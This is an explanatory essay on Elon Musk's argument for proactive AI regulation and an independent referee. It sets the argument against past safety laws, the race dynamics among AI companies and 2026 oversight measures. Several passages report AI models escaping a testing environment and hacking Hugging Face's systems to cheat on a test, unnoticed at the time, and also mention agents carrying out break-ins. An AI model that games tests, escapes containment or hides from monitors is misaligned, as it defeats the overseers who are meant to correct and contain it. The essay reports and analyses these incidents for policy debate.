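# Elon Musk's argument for proactive AI regulation and an independent referee

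## What Musk argued, from 2014 to the Bletchley Park summit

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, has argued since 2014 for proactive regulation of artificial intelligence, meaning that governments should oversee it before it does serious harm. He thinks governments normally regulate reactively, making rules only after damage and public outcry. In 2023 he began calling for a "referee", an independent body to watch all the leading AI companies, and by 2026 he had moved toward having those companies test one another's models.

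Musk made the case most fully on July 15, 2017, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada, where Tesla was building a battery factory, interviewed him in front of about thirty governors. Sandoval asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk thought that robots would eventually do everything better than people, but he began by saying that he had seen the most advanced AI and that people "should be really concerned about it", according to the transcript at The Singju Post, a site that publishes transcripts of talks. He said people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street, because the danger seemed "so ethereal". He called AI "a rare case" that needs proactive regulation, since "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late". A second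 transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, and the same-day news report by Morris (2017), *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, differ from this wording only in small ways.

Musk then compared AI with industries that governments already regulate. He said that car accidents, airplane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food had harmed "a set of individuals within society", but never society as a whole. Slow regulation of those industries had, in his view, been bad but tolerable. He called AI, by contrast, "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". The field's term for this is existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

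Yet Musk also held up the agencies created this way as a model. The Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency regulated his cars, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated his rockets, which he said could be "pretty irksome". But he argued that even libertarians, if asked, would not want to abolish the FAA and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners after a bad quarter. He wanted something like the FAA for AI, set up without waiting for the disasters that usually come first.

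Musk did not favor regulation in general. Earlier in the same interview, before AI came up, he had complained that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody goes back and gets rid of them, and he cited old state laws that required someone to walk ahead of every automobile with a lantern. He said he was against over-regulation of AI too.

Musk said the greatest danger was "deep intelligence in the network", which could start a war by manipulating information. He gave the hypothetical example of an AI told to maximize the value of a stock portfolio. It could buy defense shares, bet against consumer companies, hack an airline's routing server to send a passenger jet over a war zone, and tell forces on the ground that an enemy aircraft was overhead. He based the example on the shooting-down of a Malaysian airliner near the border of Ukraine and Russia, but stressed that he did not think this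 was what had happened.

He ended his answer by saying that companies have to race to build AI because a competitor that builds it first "will crush you", and because shareholders will want to know why their company is not going faster. Regulators therefore have to tell "all the teams in the game" to pause and make sure the technology is safe, he said, and the companies can go ahead once the regulators are convinced.

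### The argument in five steps

Musk spoke off the cuff and did not number his points. Put in order, they come to this:

1. Regulation normally follows harm. Bad things happen, the public protests, and only after years of delay and industry opposition does a government set up an agency.
2. The harms behind earlier regulation struck some people. AI threatens civilization as a whole.
3. So with AI, waiting for the harm could be fatal, because there might be no chance to write the rules afterward.
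4. No company can slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it.
5. So government must oversee all of them.

Steps 1 to 3 are about timing, and steps 4 and 5 are about who has to act. A person can accept one part without the other. Someone who thinks AI is about as dangerous as cars might still want a regulator because they expect companies in a race to skimp on safety. It's also possible to be very afraid of extinction but doubt that a government agency would prevent it.

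Step 3 also combines two reasons why rules might come too late. One is that humanity might not survive the first disaster, and the other is that the technology moves too fast for a ten-year rulemaking process to catch up. In 2017 Musk relied mainly on the first reason. He also mentioned the pace of progress to the governors, citing AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, but he didn't directly compare that pace with the pace of rulemaking until 2018.

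Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked how leaders should approach something so large, and Musk advised learning as much as possible first. Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona, who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, was surprised to hear a call for rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He asked what they would contain beyond an order to slow down. Musk replied that the government did not even have insight at that point. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that he wanted a federal agency right away, whose first task would be to gain that insight. Regulations to protect the public would follow once the agency understood the situation.

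Musk expected AI companies to object that rules would drive the industry to China. He thought this was plainly false, because Boeing had not moved to China to escape the FAA. The example is a fair reply to the worry that American companies would leave, but it does not address Chinese companies already there, and under step 5 government must oversee everyone in the race. Musk returned to the subject of China in 2023.

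On a Tesla earnings call in August 2017, a few weeks after the governors' meeting, Musk said that anything that puts the public at risk "deserves at least insight from the government", and that insight "is different from oversight". He has used both words ever since. Insight means access to what the companies are building, while oversight means the power to set and enforce rules. He added that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, and called that reading of his speech a straw man. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed his remarks in full.

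### The other statements, 2014 to 2023

Musk began warning publicly about AI three years before the governors' meeting, at first without proposing any policy. In a tweet dated August 3, 2014, he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and urged great care with AI, which he called "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014) reproduced the tweet in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. Musk was then running Tesla and SpaceX and had no AI company.

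Musk brought up regulation on October 24, 2014, at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Answering an audience question, he said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps both national and international, as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. The remark was tentative, and people mostly remember the next part, in which he compared building AI to "summoning the demon".

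In 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, as a nonprofit laboratory. He left after a power struggle with Sam Altman, its chief executive, according to press accounts summarized in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’* (Mollman, 2023). Musk said in 2023, years after the event, that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Barack Obama to urge AI regulation.

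At the South by Southwest festival in Austin on March 11, 2018, Musk called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", dropping the "potentially" from his earlier comparison. MedCity News' *Elon Musk* also reported him saying that he did not normally favor regulation, but that a serious danger to the public called for "a public body that has insight and then oversight" to confirm that everyone was developing AI safely. He had also put insight before oversight when speaking to Governor Ducey.

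By September 7, 2018, Musk sounded defeated. He said on Joe Rogan's podcast that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, but that this had been "futile" and "nobody listened". Indie Auto's *Elon Musk’s infamous interview* (2018) lists Obama, Congress and the governors as the people he said he had tried to persuade. He told Rogan that he had become more fatalistic and so worried less.

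Musk gave his most detailed version of step 1 in the same conversation. In the Singju Post transcript, he describes a new technology causing damage or death, followed by an outcry, an investigation and, years later, an insight committee, rulemaking and finally oversight. His example was the seat belt. The evidence for it was overwhelming, but he recalled that the car industry still fought off a requirement for more than a decade. With AI, he said, "You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous." This makes explicit the second reason behind step 3, speed. He made the same point in an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, where he described regulation as "slow and linear" and the threat as exponential.

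His next major push came in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, when he told Tesla investors that AI development needed "some kind of, like, regulatory authority". That month he also joined hundreds of technology experts in signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A pause that covers every developer is the obvious answer to step 4, since nobody falls behind if everyone stops. In April the *Financial Times* reported that he was planning his own AI company. He launched it, as xAI, in July, and from then on he was calling for oversight of an industry in which he competed.

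The word "referee" became prominent in Musk's argument on September 13, 2023, when Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators held a closed forum on AI at the Capitol with technology executives, researchers, and labor and civil rights groups. Musk told reporters afterward that the key point was the need for a referee, as in sports, to make sure that "players obey the rules, play fairly". He had also used a sports comparison in 2017, when he wanted regulators to hold back every team, but he had not called them referees. He repeated that "we have to be proactive rather than reactive" (SiliconANGLE, *Musk says AI could 'kill us all'*, 2023; Sankaran, *Elon Musk warns of 'civilisational risk' posed by AI at historic gathering*, 2023). He also said the chance that AI "will kill us all" was low but above zero.

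When asked whether Congress was ready to regulate AI, Musk answered "not yet". Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'* describes the sequence he had in mind: a group forms to understand the situation, it proposes rules, industry objects, a rough consensus emerges, and the result becomes law or regulation. He thought a standalone agency similar to the FAA was likely "at some point".

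Seven weeks later the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to a Reuters report carried by The Star, Musk told reporters on the opening day, November 1, that the aim was "a framework for insight", so that there would be "at least a third-party referee, an independent referee", able to "observe what leading AI companies are doing and at least sound the alarm" when it had concerns. DW's *AI summit in UK seeks global consensus on mitigating risk* (2023) also quotes these remarks. Musk worried that governments would "jump the gun" and write rules for something they did not understand. *Elon Musk calls for the AI summit to establish 'third-party referee'* (Villegas, 2023) reports that he told reporters "you've got to start with insight before you do oversight" and admitted that he did not know what the fair rules were.

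The next day he held a public conversation with Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, which Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?* transcribed. Musk said most software needs no regulator because a crashed app is not a catastrophe, but a digital superintelligence might endanger the public. He said regulation would be annoying, though he agreed with all but perhaps one percent of the regulations his companies dealt with, and he compared regulators to referees, whom nobody proposes removing from sports.

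Sunak asked whether governments could build up expertise fast enough. Musk estimated that AI was becoming at least five times more capable every year, and granted that governments were not used to such speed. But he said that even without firm regulations or any means of enforcement, "simply having insight and being able to highlight concerns to the public" would be very powerful. "Well, hopefully we can do better than that," Sunak answered. He had just described an agreement between companies and governments that governments should ideally test models before release.

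Musk had changed his position on China since 2017, when he dismissed the subject with the Boeing example. He now called Chinese participation essential and thought safety rules would be more or less moot without it. He was hopeful because Chinese leaders had taken AI safety seriously when he raised it with them earlier that year, and because China had come to the summit.

### From a pause to an alarm

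The regulators Musk described to Sandoval in 2017 could make every company pause until the regulators were satisfied. At Bletchley Park, he instead described a referee that would watch the companies and voice concerns.

Musk had already told the governors in 2017 that insight came first, and the sequence he laid out at the Senate in September 2023 still ended in binding rules. His Bletchley Park sentence uses "at least" twice, which suggests that he was describing a minimum. But his view that this minimum would be worth a great deal even if nothing followed it does seem new in November 2023. He had described insight in 2017 as the agency's first task, and by the time he spoke to Sunak it could be most of the agency's work.

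He was also less definite about who would do it. In 2017 he proposed a government agency, and in 2018 "a public body". On November 1, 2023, he described the referee as an independent third party, and a day later he recommended "for government to be a referee". These proposals are compatible, since a government can be independent of the companies, but they would mean building different institutions.

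The weaker version, a body that sees trouble early and tells the public, is a sensible response to steps 1 to 3, where the problem is that everyone finds out too late. It does much less about step 4, because a company that hears the warning still has competitors that nobody has ordered to stop. Someone with the power to stop them all would have to act on the warning. That is the old sequence of public outcry followed by rulemaking, and it helps only if the outcry comes before the disaster and the rulemaking is much faster than it was for seat belts.

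## Whether rules made after the harm would come too late

### How earlier safety laws came about

Faulty drugs, one of the examples Musk gave the governors, fit his claim that rules normally follow harm. By the 1930s most people involved agreed that the US drug law of 1906 was obsolete, but a bill to replace it sat in Congress for five years. In September 1937, a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which patients had taken safely as a tablet or powder. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze, and the company had checked the mixture only for flavor, appearance and fragrance. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

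*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) points out that selling an untested drug was legal at the time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the company had called the drug an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. President Franklin Roosevelt signed a new law on June 25, 1938. From then on, manufacturers had to prove that a drug was safe before they could sell it, according to *Part II* of the FDA's own history.

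Musk said the long delay comes after the public outcry. In this case it came before the deaths, and once the public was angry, Congress took only about eight months to act. Ballentine credits the law with sparing the US a disaster like the one that thalidomide, a sedative that causes severe birth defects, brought to Germany and England a generation later. Preventing a later disaster is about the best that anyone can hope for from rules written in response to an earlier one.

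The FAA, which Musk cites as a model, was also created after people had died. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. In the spring of 1958, civil and military aircraft collided twice. President Dwight Eisenhower asked Congress for a new agency that June and signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23, as the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* recounts. But *Air Law*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, notes that Eisenhower had appointed an adviser on aviation facilities in February 1956, four months before the Grand Canyon crash. The adviser's report recommended an independent agency, but it took several tragedies to get Congress to act.

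Cars fit Musk's account best. When President Lyndon Johnson signed the first national vehicle safety law in September 1966, he said that more than 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads that century, 50,000 of them in the previous year. He recalled telling the Senate ten years earlier that the death toll required prompt action (LBJ Library, *Remarks at the Signing*, 1966). Carmakers resisted at first. The University of Delaware Library partly credits *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the consumer activist Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the industry, for the law.

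But aviation is one exception. By 1958, the government had been regulating flight for 32 years. The FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration* says that Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 at the urging of the aviation industry, whose leaders thought airplanes would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. The act came after flying had killed many pilots but before mass air travel. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile of the first federal aviation regulator, he issued the first rules on December 31 of the same year, only seven months after the act. The FAA is therefore a mixed example for Musk, because it reorganized a system that industry had asked for.

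Nuclear power is another exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission control of the technology, and the 1954 act let private companies build reactors only under license. The first full-scale American nuclear power plant did not open until 1957, so the licensing rules came before the industry. But the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown the technology's danger in 1945.

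The clearest case of proactive regulation is recombinant DNA, the splicing together of genes from different organisms. Biologists worried about what might escape from their laboratories, so they voluntarily stopped some experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976, while the hazard was still hypothetical, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, write that the original fears appear to have been "greatly overstated". They still consider the episode a remarkable success, because the NIH loosened the rules as biologists learned more. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* dates one large revision to December 1978, when new guidelines suggested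 that the burden of proof should fall on people who wanted special precautions. Musk complained in 2017 that regulations are immortal, but the NIH changed these substantially within two and a half years.

Step 1 of Musk's argument describes a strong tendency with exceptions. Controls came early when the industry or the scientists wanted them, or when the government already owned the technology. AI fits these conditions poorly. The NIH could insist on its guidelines because it paid for much of the research, whereas private companies build the leading AI models.

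### "More dangerous than nukes"

Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons supports step 2, that AI threatens everyone. His 2014 tweet used the comparison only to describe how dangerous AI might become. In Austin in 2018, he also used it to argue for regulation, asking why AI had no regulatory oversight when nobody would let just anyone build nuclear warheads. He limited the claim to digital superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said narrow systems such as self-driving software would eliminate jobs and improve weapons but did not threaten the human species.

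The nuclear analogy holds for scale and irreversibility. A large nuclear war or the loss of human control over a superintelligence could kill billions of people, and nobody would get to try again with better rules.

The comparison between AI and the atomic bomb is weaker in other respects. Governments built the bomb as a weapon, while private companies build AI and sell it to the public for mostly harmless uses. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can count. Training a leading AI model takes large data centers, which are hard to hide, but the finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. In 1937 FDA inspectors went through thousands of order slips and helped recover more than 234 of the 240 gallons of the poisonous elixir. Nobody could recover a leaked model that way, which is one reason to make rules early.

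Physicists can calculate how much plutonium makes a bomb, but researchers do not agree on which abilities would make an AI system a threat to civilization. They also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. By the end of August 1945 nobody doubted that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, whereas AI researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from nearly zero to more than half. How dangerous something is depends on how likely the disaster is as well as how bad it would be. Musk gave no probability in 2018 when he called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", so his comparison covers only how bad the disaster would be. In 2023 he called the chance that AI would kill everyone low.

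Step 3, however, requires only a realistic chance of a disaster that nobody could recover from. Congress could learn from the elixir and Grand Canyon disasters because nearly everyone in the country survived them. Nick Bostrom, whose book Musk recommended in 2014, had argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, since an error would leave nobody to learn from it. Musk's critics mostly disputed the claims around this reasoning, not the reasoning itself. It does not show that such a disaster is likely or which rule would prevent it, and it assumes that no smaller failure would come first and give people time to act.

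### The Collingridge dilemma and the critics of 2017

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, as the NIH's guidelines proved to be. Most of Musk's critics in 2017 worried about acting too early, while Musk worries about acting too late, which he says might be impossible with AI as well as expensive.

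Governor Ducey was one of them, and Musk's answer was to gain insight before writing rules. Ducey's objection is weaker now that lawmakers can examine powerful models that people use every day. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports a newer objection from Eric Burlison, a Republican congressman from Missouri. At a hearing on December 2, Burlison asked what good a regulation would do if it took two or three years to develop and the technology looked entirely different by then. He and Musk agree that AI moves faster than Congress, but Musk concludes that Congress should start sooner, while Burlison thinks it should first find out where existing laws fall short.

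Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, asked Musk a sharper question through the news site TechCrunch in July 2017. He said a regulation changes nothing unless it changes something people do now, and asked which behavior Musk wanted to change. Musk had told the governors that companies should pause until regulators were satisfied, but he had not said what would satisfy them. Brooks's objection was very good in 2017, but it is much weaker now. At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, asked Congress to make companies test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents and give independent evaluators access. A rule could change all of those behaviors, although nobody has shown that this would be enough to control a superintelligence.

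The policy analyst Adam Thierer has given the fullest defense of the opposite default. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking first, and that society should deal with problems as they arise. He thinks a government that plans around worst cases will prevent the best ones, and that nobody will notice the inventions that never appeared. Drug law provides some evidence for his view. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the stricter rules of 1962 had cut the number of new drugs by more than half.

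Thierer allows an exception for harms that are tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The AI break-ins of 2026 were tangible and immediate, but not irreversible or catastrophic. Musk's defenders can accept this exception and still object that an AI catastrophe might not become tangible and immediate until it was too late to prevent. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much evidence should come before a rule.

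Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), objected to Musk's tone. In a broadcast from his home on July 23, 2017, he called doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible" and pointed to the lives AI could save through better diagnosis and safer cars. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited, which was more an insult than an argument. A better reply is that a technology can save lives and still need a regulator, as airplanes and medicines do. The benefits Zuckerberg described are real, but they do not affect whether a disaster is possible. Johnson lists Meta among the companies whose models carried out hacks in the second half of 2026.

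AI researchers had a more substantial complaint, that Musk was drawing attention away from nearer harms. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected their replies. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called Musk's fear a distraction from issues such as jobs and weapons, and preferred research on "AI guardians" that would monitor other AI systems. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales had surveyed 300 leading researchers, most of whom expected machines as smart as humans to take at least 50 more years. He did want immediate regulation, but of "the stupid AI we have today", with its biased algorithms and threats to privacy. The author Martin Ford thought Musk's concerns were legitimate but probably 30 to 50 years away, and feared that restrictions would help China.

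Musk's distinction between narrow AI and superintelligence answers part of this, since a government can regulate biased algorithms and also prepare for something worse. It is also now hard to argue that regulators have half a century to spare. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). The agent still fails on most projects, and none of this proves that extinction is likely. Ford listed cybercrime among the nearer dangers, and by 2026 the systems escaping their developers' control were doing so by hacking, so the near-term and long-term dangers now partly overlap.

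### Early rules can be late too

The European Union tried to regulate AI before a disaster. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law took effect in stages from 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026). The first date is more than six and a half years after the proposal.

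The postponement from August 2026 to December 2027 lasts 16 months, which is longer than the 13 months AI agents took to go from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

Musk was right that lawmaking is slow compared with AI. In 2018 he said that nobody could take ten years to regulate AI, and by July 2026 he was saying that even six months was a long delay, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. But the European law was proactive and is still slow. Its drafters also ran into the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, because they wrote the proposal before ChatGPT existed and legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Europe has acted, since those duties began in August 2025, but starting to write rules before the harm occurs does not guarantee that they will be ready in time.

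Congress passed the 1938 drug law within months of the elixir deaths. Disasters make legislators act faster, but that doesn't help if the disaster itself would be intolerable. Executive agencies can sometimes move quickly without one. MacCracken needed seven months in 1926, and the Trump administration finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models about two months after an executive order of June 2, 2026, though Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not disclose the framework's contents.

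### Whether smaller incidents give enough warning

Reactive regulation might still work if AI causes survivable accidents before an unsurvivable one. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a survivable accident in which its models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and code. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the models did this to cheat on an internal test. Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of Hugging Face, called it a "wake-up call".

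Politicians responded within days. On July 23, two congressmen, one from each party, proposed letting federal officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Six House members proposed mandatory security audits by accredited auditors. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and that OpenAI itself described the incident as a warning about more capable AI. In November, 26 House members formed a caucus on AI safety. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, found it notable that seven were Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI.

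This is decent evidence against the most pessimistic reading of step 3, because there was a warning, nobody died, and people in power noticed. At the December hearing, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors light regulation, traced the incidents to human decisions, since people had designed the test environments and started the runs. He thought existing law could hold those people to a standard of reasonable care.

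Existing law may not reach that far. Johnson notes that the main US hacking statute requires specific intent to access a computer without authorization, and in many of the reported cases no human had asked for a break-in. The FDA had a similar problem in 1937, when it had to prosecute a mass poisoning as a labeling offense.

The warning also depended on someone noticing it. In a July 31 letter, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". A more capable system might hide its failures better, or its first visible failure might be the serious one. On December 2, 19 weeks after the disclosure, lawmakers were still preparing their bills. That is not slow by the standards of 1956, when Congress took two years and needed two more collisions before it acted, but AI agents improve a great deal in two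 years.

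## What a government referee could see and do

In steps 4 and 5 of his argument, Musk argues that no AI company can slow down alone, so government must oversee all of them. He would be wrong about this if companies could be careful without government oversight, or if the government made a bad referee.

### The race as a game

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down for safety work or speed up. The payoffs below are illustrative, and only their order matters.

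| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A speeds up** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race. But if B slows down, A gets 4 by speeding up and only 3 by slowing down. If B speeds up, A gets 1 by speeding up and nothing by slowing down. So whatever B does, A does better by speeding up, and the same is true for B. They race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

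Suppose a government imposes a fine of 2 on any company that speeds up. Speeding up then brings 2 if the other company slows down and minus 1 if it doesn't, so both companies slow down and get 3 each. But without the fine, speeding up gains a company 1 whatever the other does, so the fine deters it only if the company expects the referee to catch more than half of all violations. Training happens in private, so a speed limit does very little unless someone can inspect the training.

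An unregulated third developer, perhaps in another country, weakens the rule. If it races while A and B obey, they might fall behind and both get 0, when they could have had 1 by racing too. They would then lobby against the rule, and their government would have some reason to listen. But if A and B are a year ahead of the third developer, they can slow down by several months and keep their lead, so a national rule can be worth having.

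The table assumes that both companies think the danger is real. A company that doesn't may prefer the race, and the case for regulating it has to rest on the harm to everyone else, which the table leaves out. Companies also make this choice repeatedly, which gives them a chance to build trust. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks competition can even make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. This is plausible for cheap practices but less so for slowing down, which means losing market share, and Amodei doesn't rely on it there. According to Lockwood's notes on a January 2026 essay, Amodei expected the commercial race to intensify and wrote that "the only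 solution is legislation".

### The slowdown debate of September 2026

On September 12, 2026 (Nolan, 2026), Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

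Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wanted government help with the agreement between companies, including an antitrust waiver, because competition law can treat rivals who agree to hold back their products as a cartel. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both agreed the same day, according to *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had asked the government to build the means to control the pace of AI development.

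David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, and to stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted to discipline the companies through product liability rather than an approval regime. He also said the fear was "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

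Sacks was right that Anthropic was already free to slow down, but in the table that means it was free to choose 0. The companies lacked a lawful way to slow down together and a way to check that the others were doing it. Liability would help a little because, like the fine, it makes speeding up more expensive. But courts award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

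The episode can also be read more cynically. A company loses nothing by calling for a slowdown if it expects the government to refuse, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 two months later. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leader has the most to gain from freezing everyone's position. OpenAI, which Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic, also agreed to the slowdown, which counts somewhat against the cynical reading. Still, companies facing a real dilemma would say much the same thing as companies that only want to look responsible, so the episode is consistent with step 4 but doesn't prove it.

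Trump answered on September 13 from his golf resort in Ireland. He said guardrails were possible, but also that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that negative forces were raising things that would not happen. Fortune reported that in May he had canceled the signing of an AI executive order because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

This is a bigger problem for step 5 than anything Sacks said. Musk treats government as outside the race, but Trump spoke as if the United States were competing in it, with China in the place of company B, and nobody can fine both countries. The two governments took one small step that same month by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

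### Insight before oversight

To address the worry that officials would regulate badly, Musk proposed that they learn first and only then "decide what rules are appropriate to ensure public safety", as he said on the 2017 earnings call that Korosec covered. In a November 2018 interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, he suggested that a government committee spend a year or two gaining insight and then write rules in consultation with industry. He described the same sequence to the television host Tucker Carlson in April 2023, and said he hoped the major companies would accept the rules, if grudgingly.

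It is a sensible order, but AI now changes much more in a year or two than it did in 2018. A committee that waited until it understood the technology would be studying models that companies had already replaced. The committee would instead have to learn and regulate at the same time, probably starting with rules that give it information, such as a duty to report incidents. Consultation also gives companies a chance to stall, as Musk knew from the history of the seat belt.

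"Insight" and "oversight" cover four different powers: observing what companies are doing, warning the public, setting rules, and stopping a release. A referee could have any of these without the others. Four arrangements made since 2023 provide some of them. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, a group of governments and eight companies agreed on testing models before release, and Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute to do the testing. Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing on June 2, 2026. Ten days later, his administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI).

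| Arrangement | Observe | Warn | Set rules | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park agreement and UK institute | Yes, if the company agrees | Yes | No | No |
| June 2 executive order | Yes, if the company agrees | Barely, since testers must keep company information confidential | Only the threshold for review | No |
| June 12 export controls | No | No | No | Yes |
| September 29 accord | Through auditors the companies hire | To the company's own board | Voluntary standards | No |

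### Observing and warning

To see what AI companies are building, a referee needs access to unreleased models, people who can test them, and a legal right to demand that access. Testers are scarce because AI companies want the same engineers and pay them far more. The British institute has good people but was set up without that legal right. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies in the testing agreement, which The Week's *When Rishi met Elon* called "landmark", had not yet let the institute test their models before release. By the end of that year, the institute had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. China signed the summit's general declaration but not the testing agreement.

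A referee outside the United States may also depend on the US government for access to American companies' models. When the European Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, Anthropic said it needed permission from the US government, which was reluctant to share the model abroad, according to people whom CNBC interviewed and PPC Land cites.

The June order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), has narrower aims than Musk's referee. It covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones qualify, using a classified test. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

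A check just before release would also miss accidents during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have not been enough. He wants mandatory incident reporting, a power to investigate, and more information about how companies use their models internally. The evaluators Amodei proposed would cover some of this, because they would examine training as well as finished models. They had started work at Anthropic by November, but at Anthropic's invitation.

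A referee needs fewer powers to issue a warning, but it must be free to publish and credible enough that people listen. It loses credibility with every false alarm. Government access under the June order comes with nondisclosure requirements, so an official who found something frightening might be unable to tell the public.

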